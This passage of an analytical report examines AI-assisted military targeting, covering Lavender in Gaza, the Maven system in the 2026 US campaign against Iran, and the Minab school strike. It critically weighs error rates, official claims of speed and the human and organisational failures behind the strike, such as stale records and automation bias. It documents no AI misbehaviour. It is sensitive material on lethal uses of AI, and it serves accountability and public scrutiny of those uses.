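The 10 percent is a share of the people marked, not of all civilians. If 3,700 of Gaza's roughly 2.27 million civilians were on the list, Lavender misclassified only about one in 600 of them. Its developers could truthfully call that very accurate, but in a population this large, even a rare mistake affects thousands of people.

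None of this shows how many of those people died. Lavender's list contained potential targets, and Abraham gives no total for the strikes on them. IEMed, a research institute on the Mediterranean region, lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns about Israel's systems (IEMed, 2025). Such assessments might have shown whether the error rate in the strikes matched the rate in the sample.

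### What the military denies

The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer explanation, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that an analyst must examine each suggestion independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. It said an operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of expected harm to civilians.

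The IDF describes its rules and the officers described practice, so both accounts could be accurate if officers broke the rules or applied them very loosely. But the accounts contradict each other on some points. The IDF says it never sets an acceptable number of civilian deaths by category of target, while Abraham's sources describe fixed limits for junior militants.

The military's denial that it uses prediction also conflicts with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of the AI centre at the military's Unit 8200 described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He may have meant a tool other than Lavender, but the military was evidently using a tool of this kind. The IDF has also changed how it describes the Gospel. In November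 2023 it advertised "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", but it now says that the software can't generate targets on its own.

Kochavi's comparison and the lecture are on record. The figures of 20 seconds, 10 percent and 37,000 names, and the limits on civilian deaths, all come from unnamed officers. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems. But the officers had first-hand experience, several of them agreed on the main points, and some defended what they had done, so they probably did not invent their accounts, though they may have generalised from their own units.

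The Associated Press reported in 2025 that officers had caught serious mistakes. In one case, software had mistaken a list of high school students sitting an exam for a list of potential militants, which could have put about 1,000 teenagers at risk. In another, an officer noticed only by chance that a machine translation had made an innocent conversation look incriminating. So at least some staff were reading the material rather than rubber-stamping it, though not reliably enough to catch every error.

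The IDF argues that its software makes targeting more accurate. In a Washington Post report that the NZ Herald republished, it said the tools had "minimised collateral damage", and one reserve officer has told a researcher that AI beat human analysts in a live test. Neither the IDF nor the officer has published results that others could check, and no independent test of the 10 percent figure has appeared.

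### Who decides what counts as a target

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who has written about the Gospel, argues that claims of precision confuse whether a weapon hits the designated target with whether anyone should have designated it. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, wrote in The Conversation that Lavender and Where's Daddy? together automate the find, fix, track and target steps. She and Neil Renic, who works on the ethics of war, have also argued that systematic killing encourages people to treat others as objects to process.

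The number of targets a system produces depends on the rule for what counts as a target. If officers loosen the rule, the count rises even though the enemy has no more fighters or weapons than before. B. said that on days without enough names, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that when the definition of a Hamas operative was broad, Lavender began to pick police and civil defence staff.

Buildings raise the same difficulty. In the first five days of the war, Israel struck 2,687 targets, of which 1,329 were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers, universities, banks and government offices. Sources told +972 Magazine that these strikes were meant to put pressure on Hamas through civilians, although each target's file contained some link to an armed group. "There is no building that does not have something of Hamas in it," a former intelligence official said. If one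 office can make a whole tower a target, the military will keep identifying towers as targets even with better data. The military says all these attacks had legitimate military targets.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. In his view, fixing every error in the software would not remove the main harm, because the military could still use the target files to justify the same bombing one building at a time.

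A rising count can also reflect real discoveries. The officer who lectured in Tel Aviv said that in 2021 the system had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads, who are clearly military targets. To distinguish discoveries from a looser definition of a target, an outsider would need to know the threshold in force each day and how many targets of each kind it produced, neither of which the military has published.

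An even larger figure became public in 2026. Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata u Gazi*, relaying a Guardian report, describes a presentation by the Israeli arms company Elbit. The company credited Tzayad, a digital command system separate from the Gospel and Lavender, with 850,000 "real-time" intelligence targets on all fronts by the end of 2025, or about 1,040 a day. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, said that even 50 a day would be hard to vet properly. Elbit then said that the figure covered operational data and system activity and was not a count of enemy targets. The same presentation listed just over 46,000 strikes, about one for every 18 items in the 850,000 figure.

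### How much was policy

Commanders chose the thresholds, the categories and the number of civilians they were prepared to kill. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* attributes civilian harm to these methods of fighting as well as to the tools. It cites Israeli military data indicating that 83 percent of the Palestinians killed by Israeli forces in Gaza up to May 2025 were civilians. That figure includes ground fighting and strikes that didn't involve Lavender, so it doesn't measure the software's performance. But if every strike had killed only its target, a 10 percent error rate would have meant that only 10 percent of those killed were civilians.

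A hypothetical example shows how limits on civilian deaths can matter more than accurate identification. Suppose an army bombs 1,000 homes, killing five civilian bystanders in each, and in 100 of the homes the man it targets is a misidentified civilian. It kills 5,100 civilians in total. Perfect identification would prevent 100 strikes and save 600 of them. Carrying out all 1,000 strikes but killing one bystander per home instead of five would save 4,000.

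B.'s account supports this reasoning. He said that after the first week, the army lowered the limit for a junior militant from 15 civilians to five, and attacking became "really difficult" because a family at home could rule out a strike. The army later raised the limit again. B. attributed the change in what officers could bomb to the limit and mentioned no change in the software.

Software still affected how many strikes were possible. An army that did not know who the junior militants were could not have bombed tens of thousands of their homes under any policy. *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (Neustein, 2026) defends Lavender on the grounds that Israel had to work quickly because of the hostages and foreign pressure for a short war, and that relying on human checks alone might have led it to use less precise methods. The time pressure was real, but Neustein assumes that the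 army would have bombed just as much without Lavender's names. It might have attacked fewer homes, as it had in earlier wars. The number of strikes depended on both policy and software, but policy better explains the deaths in each strike.

The officers disagree about how long the bombing of junior suspects lasted. One, whom Abraham calls E., said it took place only in the first week or two, while others described Lavender's lists expanding for weeks after that. If E. is right, much of this bombing came before the army gave its sweeping approval to Lavender, which would strengthen the case that policy mattered more. He said the army stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The army still had names left, and another officer recalled that when it called off a strike, his unit moved to the next target, because "you have another 36,000 waiting".

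## The air campaign against Iran: 1,000 targets in 24 hours

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. US forces, which called their part Operation Epic Fury, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the 38 days before a ceasefire. Officials partly credited AI, and people now often cite these totals as evidence of what AI can do in war. The totals measure throughput, and officials did not publish sensor-to-shooter times.

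### What officials credited to AI

Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), made the best-known claim about AI's speed in a video on 11 March. He said AI tools "can turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into ...", while humans would always decide what to shoot and when. He did not identify the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He also didn't specify the processes, but he had just described software that sifts through data in seconds, so he probably meant searching intelligence, which is only part of the work between finding a target and striking it.

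*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, made his remark about one system replacing eight or nine at a Palantir conference the next day. In May he linked Maven to the whole campaign, saying that the operation had used it for strikes "across the entire battle space, 13,000 targets in 38 days" (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* went further and said that US forces had carried out all these strikes "with AI assistance". Stanley's statement doesn't establish that, because Maven is also a shared map and a channel for orders, so a target can pass through it without an AI model having found or ranked it. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war.

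It did release figures on how much the tools were used. Use of Maven rose by 89 percent on classified networks and 38 percent on unclassified ones, measured month to month. The peak daily number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, rose by 4,425 percent, to about 45 times its earlier level. Users went through about 20 billion tokens on one day. If that was the new peak, the old one was around 440 million. Staff clearly wanted the tools in wartime, and Stanley said his biggest fear was that computing capacity would not keep up. But the token count rises whenever someone asks a model to summarise a long document, whether or not the summary helps anyone choose a target.

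### The running total

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first-day figure in a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Later totals appear in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) and in three reports of official statements: *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (DefenseScoop, Terrill, Phillips, 2026), JNS's *Adm. Brad Cooper* and SOFX's *U.S. Strikes Hit Over 10,000 Targets in Iran* (2026). The totals are round numbers, so the daily averages are approximate.

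| Time since the start | Targets struck | Average per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 | Iran Watch |
| 72 hours | Over 1,700 | 350 | Phillips |
| 96 hours | Over 2,000 | 300 | Terrill |
| 11 days (11 March) | Over 5,500 | 500 | DefenseScoop |
| 21 days (21 March) | Over 8,000 | 250 | JNS |
| 26 days (26 March) | 10,000 | 400 | SOFX |
| 37 days (6 April) | Over 13,000 | 270 | CENTCOM |

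On the first day US forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average. Over the whole campaign they struck about 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. These are intervals between strikes, not the time each strike took, because more than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave while ships and ground units fired missiles.

After the first day the rate fell by about two thirds. Another published count, 1,250 targets after 48 hours, implies only about 250 on the second day. The software was the same on both days, so it probably did not determine the rate. More likely, the first day used up a large stock of prepared attacks. On 4 March Caine said that CENTCOM was moving away from "large deliberate strike packages" of long-range missiles and towards aircraft flying over Iran with cheaper bombs. The rate then rose to around 500 targets a day in the second week.

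Even the first day's total was only a fifth of the 5,000 targets that Maven and its users can reportedly process in a day. Aircraft, weapons and the supply of worthwhile targets are more likely to limit strikes than processing capacity is. According to Defense One, Stanley told a conference in September that the war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory.

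Outsiders cannot easily judge how many targets were available. On 11 March, when the count of targets struck stood at 5,500, President Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target". US forces went on to strike about 7,500 more. Some were probably launchers that had earlier been hidden, and others may have been sites that planners had first ranked as less important.

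### Targets, strikes and aim points

CENTCOM counts "targets struck" in its fact sheets. Each target can be a single launcher, radar or bunker, according to Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*, so one base may contain dozens. A large building may in turn need several aim points, the exact spots at which crews aim their weapons.

Cooper's figures for 3 March were nearly 2,000 targets and more than 2,000 munitions (AFP, in Malay Mail, 2026). If the munitions total was only slightly over 2,000, the average was about one weapon per target, and many of the targets were little more than aim points. But Caine had said a day earlier that US forces had delivered "tens of thousands" of pieces of ordnance, so the two men were presumably counting different things.

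Other sources reported the number of targets as the number of strikes. Breaking Defense reported 13,000 airstrikes, and Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, reported "13,000 total strikes". The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) uses the same figure, more than 2,000, for strikes on Iran's command system and for command targets struck. The two counts are equal only if forces attacked each target once.

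The campaign's final figures suggest that US forces sometimes attacked a target more than once. CENTCOM had counted over 13,000 targets by 6 April. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then reported more than 800 strikes on the last night, but the final total was still "more than 13,000". Either officials had rounded the total down or many of the late strikes hit targets already on the list.

The flight totals are also inconsistent. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) lists over 11,000 combat flights by 28 March, while the White House gives just over 10,200 sorties for the whole campaign.

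### Tenfold, or twice 2003

The tenfold increase that CSIS claims for the first day implies a limit of about 100 targets a day before Maven. Cooper described the same 24 hours as "nearly double the scale" of the first day of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq. If he meant targets, his comparison implies that US forces struck more than 500 on that day in 2003, before Maven existed, so the two claims can't both be true of the same measure.

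Later accounts also went further than Cooper's more modest comparison. On 4 March, Hegseth claimed that the campaign so far had "twice the air power" of shock and awe, according to a second transcript from Iran Watch. By August, Kane and Chaudhry were writing that the first day's tempo had "more than doubled" that of the 2003 opening.

Older records make the tenfold claim look even weaker. David Deptula, one of the main planners of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, counted 152 separate targets in its first 24 hours, excluding Iraqi army units and surface-to-air missile sites. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the Air Force's official study of that war, counted roughly 42,000 strikes in 43 days. For 2003, the Air Force's statistical summary lists about 19,900 aim points in 30 days.

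| Campaign | What was counted | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Strikes | About 42,000 in 43 days | 980 |
| Iraq, 2003 | Aim points | About 19,900 in 30 days | 660 |
| Iran, 2026 | Targets | Over 13,000 in 38 days | 342 |

The table's figures measure things too different to rank the campaigns. Many of the strikes in 1991 hit the same army units repeatedly, and most of the bombs were unguided. But the table shows that air forces sustained very large campaigns without this software, though with far more aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’* estimates that close to 300 US fighters took part in 2026. Striking 1,000 targets in a day with that force was impressive, and much of the explanation is precision weapons, which let one aircraft hit several targets in a flight.

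CSIS may have meant how much a targeting staff could process, as CENTCOM did when it reported a tenfold gain to GAO. Counting the bombs that fell on Iran can't confirm such a claim.

### A list years in the making

Kane and Chaudhry write that CENTCOM used Claude, through Maven, to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Caine's account suggests that many of these targets were chosen well before that day. He called the attack the result of "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning" against this set of targets, and said that the opening salvos had hit hundreds of "pre-planned" ones.

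The types of target fit his account. The first day's targets included headquarters, command centres, missile sites, communications, air defences, ships and submarines (Defense One, 2026). Most of these do not move, and analysts had probably known about many of them for years. The president's order reached CENTCOM at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, and the attack began at 1:15 the next morning. The commanders were waiting for the right moment, so nobody was trying to shorten those nine and a half hours.

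If CENTCOM followed the usual 72-hour cycle for air sorties, its staff began planning the first sorties three days before the first bomb fell. In 2026, CSET still described shortening that cycle as something AI might one day do. Maven could have helped the staff find sites, match weapons to targets and keep the target list current. That work is useful, but it is part of deliberate targeting, where saving a few minutes rarely matters.

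Speed matters more for the dynamic targets. In CNN's *Pentagon Gives Update on Iran War After Ceasefire Reached* (2026), Caine said on 8 April that over 4,000 of the 13,000 targets had "popped up on the battlefield" and that forces had dealt with them "immediately". That is about 31 percent of the total, or a little over 100 a day. He credited the command system and good intelligence. AI probably made the most difference with these targets, but Caine gave no response times and did not say how many dynamic targets escaped.

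Policy may also have sped up these attacks, as delegated authority did in Ukraine. Hegseth said on 2 March that forces had "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement".

### What the strikes achieved

Caine warned on 2 March that battle damage assessment would take longer than after a single raid, because CENTCOM was attacking and assessing at the same time. Two days later he said that much of its reconnaissance was being used to hunt missile launchers and drones. A reconnaissance drone searching for new targets can't also film the sites already hit, so a high tempo can delay the check on whether earlier strikes worked. Assessors in Iraq fell behind in the same way in 2003.

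By the ceasefire, Caine said US forces had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defence systems, sunk more than 90 percent of its regular fleet and destroyed over 95 percent of its naval mines. He said they and their partners had "attacked" about 90 percent of its weapons factories, and that nearly 80 percent of its nuclear industry had been "hit". A factory can survive an attack, so the last two figures are weaker evidence of damage than the others. Caine also didn't give Iran's prewar number of factories or air defence systems, which outsiders would need to check his percentages.

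Hegseth declared the missile programme "functionally destroyed". CNN's Natasha Bertrand said the same morning that Iran had kept roughly half of its missile-launching capability and thousands of attack drones, as she and her colleagues had reported the week before. Both could be partly right, since bombing a factory stops new production but leaves missiles already in a bunker.

Much less is public about mistakes. The White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate military ones, but Klare notes that The New York Times and other media reported that civilian facilities had been destroyed. The official totals do not list the sites that US forces hit in error, apart from the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 wrong sites over the campaign, and one in 100 would mean 130.

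The official statistics also omit civilian deaths. Caine's closing summary included an estimate that his forces had drunk more than 950,000 gallons of coffee, but no figure for civilians killed. The New Region, a Middle Eastern news site, reported over 1,000 deaths across Iran in the first days, in addition to those of senior officials. The United States and Israel were both bombing the country, so this early toll can't show how many civilians American strikes killed.

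### Fewer missiles fired back

The Pentagon's best argument for striking quickly is that Iran's return fire fell sharply. Hegseth described the aim as "shooting the archer instead of the arrows". By 4 March, according to Caine, Iran was launching 86 percent fewer ballistic missiles than on the first day and 73 percent fewer attack drones than in the opening days. By 10 March the declines were 90 and 83 percent. *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*, Heinrichs's data project at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, places the sharp decline in those first four days. Iran had fired more than 500 missiles and 2,000 drones by then, and 13 Americans died in the campaign, so more people could well have died if it had started more slowly.

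Launches are also a better measure than targets struck, because the campaign was supposed to stop them, but it is hard to tell why they fell. If Iran kept half of its launching capability while its missile fire dropped by 90 percent, the surviving half was firing at only about a fifth of its earlier rate, which destruction alone can't explain. Launch crews may have stayed hidden because aircraft were overhead, which would support the case for tempo. Iran may also have been saving missiles for a longer war. Its leaders were dead or out of contact, and Caine credited cyber and space operations with disrupting its communications. None of this shows how much AI contributed, since a large force with a good list of targets prepared in advance might have achieved much of the same effect.

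The fall in launches did not last. On 4 May Iran fired new barrages of missiles and drones, according to the Washington Examiner's *WATCH LIVE* (2026). The bombing also appears to have resumed by August, because a copy of a CENTCOM (2026) video page from that month lists a clip about a "13th Night of Strikes" on Iranian military targets beside one about a blockade.

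## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US campaign against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike is the best documented mistake of the campaign, but the Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so much of the public record comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. CNN reported in July that commanders had set aside warnings about old intelligence. In September Bloomberg published a fuller account, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

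### How the record went out of date

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Just Security, an online law and policy journal, adds that the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and the school got a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Bloomberg reports that the building work ended in about 2017.

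The school had a public website, and archived copies that Reuters (2026) examined place the school next to the IRGC compound.

Officials told Bloomberg that at least one American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. A source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes. That finding never reached the main targeting database or the decision-makers, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. The two accounts may describe the same lapse.

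Bloomberg says only that the analyst recorded modifications, but later versions make the warning more explicit. According to the full headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the note identified a school. In the Office of Senator Kaine's *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (2026), Tim Kaine asks why the site stayed on the target list after US intelligence had warned "that it should be removed". The analyst may have understood that the building was now a school, but the published accounts don't establish this.

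The main record still described the building as part of the base. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the record came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and that officers at US Central Command (Centcom) used it to create the coordinates for the strike. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, gave the same account. The coordinates pointed to a building that had once been military, so the missile's accuracy could not make up for the error in the record.

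### Alerts that commanders set aside

On 7 July, CNN reported on warnings separate from the analyst's note. Three people told the broadcaster that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify old information, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two of the sources said the commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Lenta.ru, a Russian news site relaying the report, names the databases involved as MIDB and MARS.

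Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and had not finished the rest when the bombing began. That order makes military sense, because information about a launcher can go out of date within an hour. A fixed building keeps its coordinates but can change its use, and a strike based on the old record then endangers civilians. If one fixed site in 1,000 changed from military to civilian use each year, about ten in every 1,000 records left unchecked for ten years would wrongly list a civilian site as military.

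The alerts showed that a record was old, but not that the building was a school. If hundreds of targets carried the same alert, Minab would not have stood out, and clearing every alert would have taken time that commanders felt they did not have.

Checking the targets need not have taken long. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare a target's record with a current satellite image and search for the site online, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours. Twenty-seven analysts could have finished in the nine and a half hours between the president's order and the first strikes, and General Caine said that planning had already gone on for months. Such a check would miss a well-hidden change of use, but the Minab school had a website and play markings on the ground.

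### Through Maven in minutes

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said this left less time to finalise targets. The IRGC's naval division was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

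In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, a task that includes assessing how each target serves the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. These figures cover preparing the lists, and Bloomberg gives no figure for how long anyone spent checking the Minab entry or how many targets a typical list contained.

The time savings were large, but a fixed target in a deliberate plan would still have been there a week later. Staff could have used the saved hours to check old records, but they used them to meet the deadline.

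Some Centcom staff expected Maven to do this checking by flagging stale or inconsistent information. Bloomberg could not establish why. One possible reason is that the software combines so many sources that users may assume it has compared them. Maven's blue outlines around protected sites could also make a building without an outline look as if someone had cleared it.

CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are compatible but differ on the decisive failure. The officials Bloomberg cites describe staff who relied on software to warn them, while CNN's sources describe senior commanders who went ahead despite a warning. If CNN is right, the commanders might have dismissed an alert from Maven too. Better training or a clearer screen could help staff who misunderstand their software, but keeping commanders from dismissing warnings to meet a deadline would require a later deadline or a rule that no commander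 can dismiss a warning alone.

The officials Bloomberg cites also blame the deadline, and they describe the disaster as the result of an accumulation of smaller decisions. Neither account presents the software as the only cause, or clearly as the main one.

### The missing review

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) describes the normal procedure for reviewing a planned target. Military lawyers scrutinise Centcom's standing target list, and people look over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare satellite images in detail. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. A reviewer with only the old file would have had little reason to ask, because the file gave no sign of a school.

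Civilian harm staff might have supplied the missing information. According to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), they help compile no-strike lists that include schools, identify areas with many civilians, and suggest smaller or more precise weapons. The Biden administration expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians whom US forces had misidentified as a threat. By 2026, review by these teams had become routine, though it was still not mandatory.

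None of them reviewed the Minab site. The officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of cuts ordered by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and partly because of a decision to keep the group out of planning and operations. The cuts had removed about 90 percent of the staff across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

Other reports give different numbers. torre.news' *Pentagon gutted civilian watchdogs before Iran school strike* (2026), citing Politico, says the total fell from around 200 to fewer than 40. Hvylya's *Hegseth slashes Pentagon civilian protection staff*, citing The Economist, says Centcom's team was cut to a third of its former size. The fall from ten to one is the best supported of these figures, because Admiral Cooper confirmed it to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

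Cooper told the senators that the other nine were "playing a key role in helping us move from compliance to culture" and were still working to reduce civilian casualties, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths*. Spreading specialists through a headquarters can be reasonable, since planners may listen more readily to a colleague than to a separate office. But this defence is weaker because none of the nine had looked at the school.

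The size of the team matters because of the number of targets. At one hour per target, ten people working 40 hours a week could review 1,000 targets in two and a half weeks, while one person would need 25 weeks. A review might not have caught the error, and the officials Bloomberg cited did not claim that it would have. But the team's job included mapping the civilians around a target, and that information was missing from the DIA's record.

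### Two missiles and six death tolls

The bombing of Iran began at about 9:45 a.m. local time. The governor of Hormozgan province, which includes Minab, said the strike on the school came about an hour later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reports that it was the start of the Iranian school week and that families were hurrying back to fetch their children.

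Bloomberg says that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. A preschool teacher told Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, that the first explosion shattered her classroom windows and that another strike followed as she was telling the children to get under their desks. She said she led them outside and told them not to look back at the burning school. Jeremy Scahill, one of the reporters, recounted her story in NPR's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

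The most detailed death toll comes from the general prosecutor in Minab, as reported in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The prosecutor counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Of the pupils on this list, 73 were boys, although many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school.

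| Killed | Who gave the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 156, including 120 pupils | Minab's prosecutor, early April | DeCamp |
| At least 156, including 120 children | Drop Site News | NPR |
| Over 150, including at least 123 children | Bloomberg | Los Angeles Times |
| 150 pupils | Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Reuters |
| At least 175 | Iran's ambassador to the UN | The Independent |
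| 168 children and 14 teachers | Iranian state media | Cohen and colleagues |

The prosecutor's total of 156 is the most credible. It accounts for each death by category, it came after the first confusion, and an Iranian official had no obvious reason to understate it. Drop Site's matching figures may come from the same list, so they may not be independent confirmation. The higher figures may include people who were first reported dead and later found, or victims counted twice. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a copy of a Military Times article, gives a total of at least 168 dead, while state media give 168 as the number of children killed.

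Even the lowest of these counts would make it the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children, by Bloomberg's reckoning.

### What the Pentagon knew afterwards

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg. But on 7 March President Trump said, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day Bellingcat, an open-source research group, said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting beside the school. ProPublica notes that no party to the war other than the United States is known to have Tomahawks.

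By then analysts had finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment, which indicated US responsibility. In a third stage, the DIA normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen reported that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. Sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the Pentagon had meant its separate inquiry to replace the third stage, so that people outside Centcom and the agencies involved could examine the case independently. One of the sources said the inquiry and the third stage could have gone ahead at the same time.

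Independence is a good reason to keep the DIA from judging an error in its own database. It is a weaker reason for Centcom to restrict access to the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers, as the same sources say it did, because commanders were still bombing Iran and could have used the information to avoid another mistake.

Cohen's first source suggested that leaders had a political motive for leaving out a standard step. In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and Hegseth later dismissed the agency's director. The source said leaders did not want a repeat. This is one person's account of other people's motives, though it would explain the omission.

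### The unreleased inquiry

The Pentagon announced its inquiry in March, and an officer from outside Centcom submitted a first version in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reports that he also called it complex, saying the school sat on an active cruise missile site. Satellite images show a fence and separate entrances, which make "on" doubtful. Missiles next door would have been a reason both to attack the base and to find out exactly where it ended.

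In July an official told Cohen that Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that it would stay unpublished at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still ongoing.

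On 26 November, after the elections, O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not yet released the findings.

The House's annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report on the strike within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would not start while the Pentagon says it is still investigating, and sending the report to a committee would not make it public. The Senate's draft also seeks the report's release. By mid-November it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). In September Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cites the strike and the cuts to civilian harm staff.

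Shortly before Bloomberg's investigation appeared, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that the United States had not taken every possible step, as the law required, to check whether the school was a military target. It said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike and another US attack the same day amounted to war crimes.

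The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians". That does not address the mission's finding, which faulted the failure to verify. Trump has conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated, and doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report.

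### Human error, software or organisation

No public evidence shows that AI misidentified the school. The wrong description came from the DIA's database, and Maven passed it on. No one has shown that Anthropic's Claude, the language model connected to Maven, had a role in targeting the school. Amnesty International USA complained in June that the public still had no information on whether AI had influenced the decision, and noted that Anthropic's chief executive had said he did not know either.

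Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human error. They said the people who compile target lists had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images and had missed public information about the school. The sources were right that the error began with people and a database, but one of the changes, a painted playground, was not very subtle. Albergotti wrote in March, before it became public that the analyst had noted the changes in 2019. Part of the failure was therefore that the organisation lost a correct observation.

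The investigators put more weight on over-reliance on AI. Their evidence is that some staff expected warnings from Maven that it did not provide, which resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, warned in Albergotti's own article about "short-circuiting critical human review". The published accounts don't include an example of someone who skipped a check on the school because of that expectation, though the full report may. Until one appears, over-reliance is a plausible contributing cause, but we can't measure its importance.

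Palantir told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. This is a convincing answer to the charge that Maven malfunctioned. But the same two people said that staff often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir has employees working inside Centcom's headquarters, so it could reasonably try to find out what users think its software checks.

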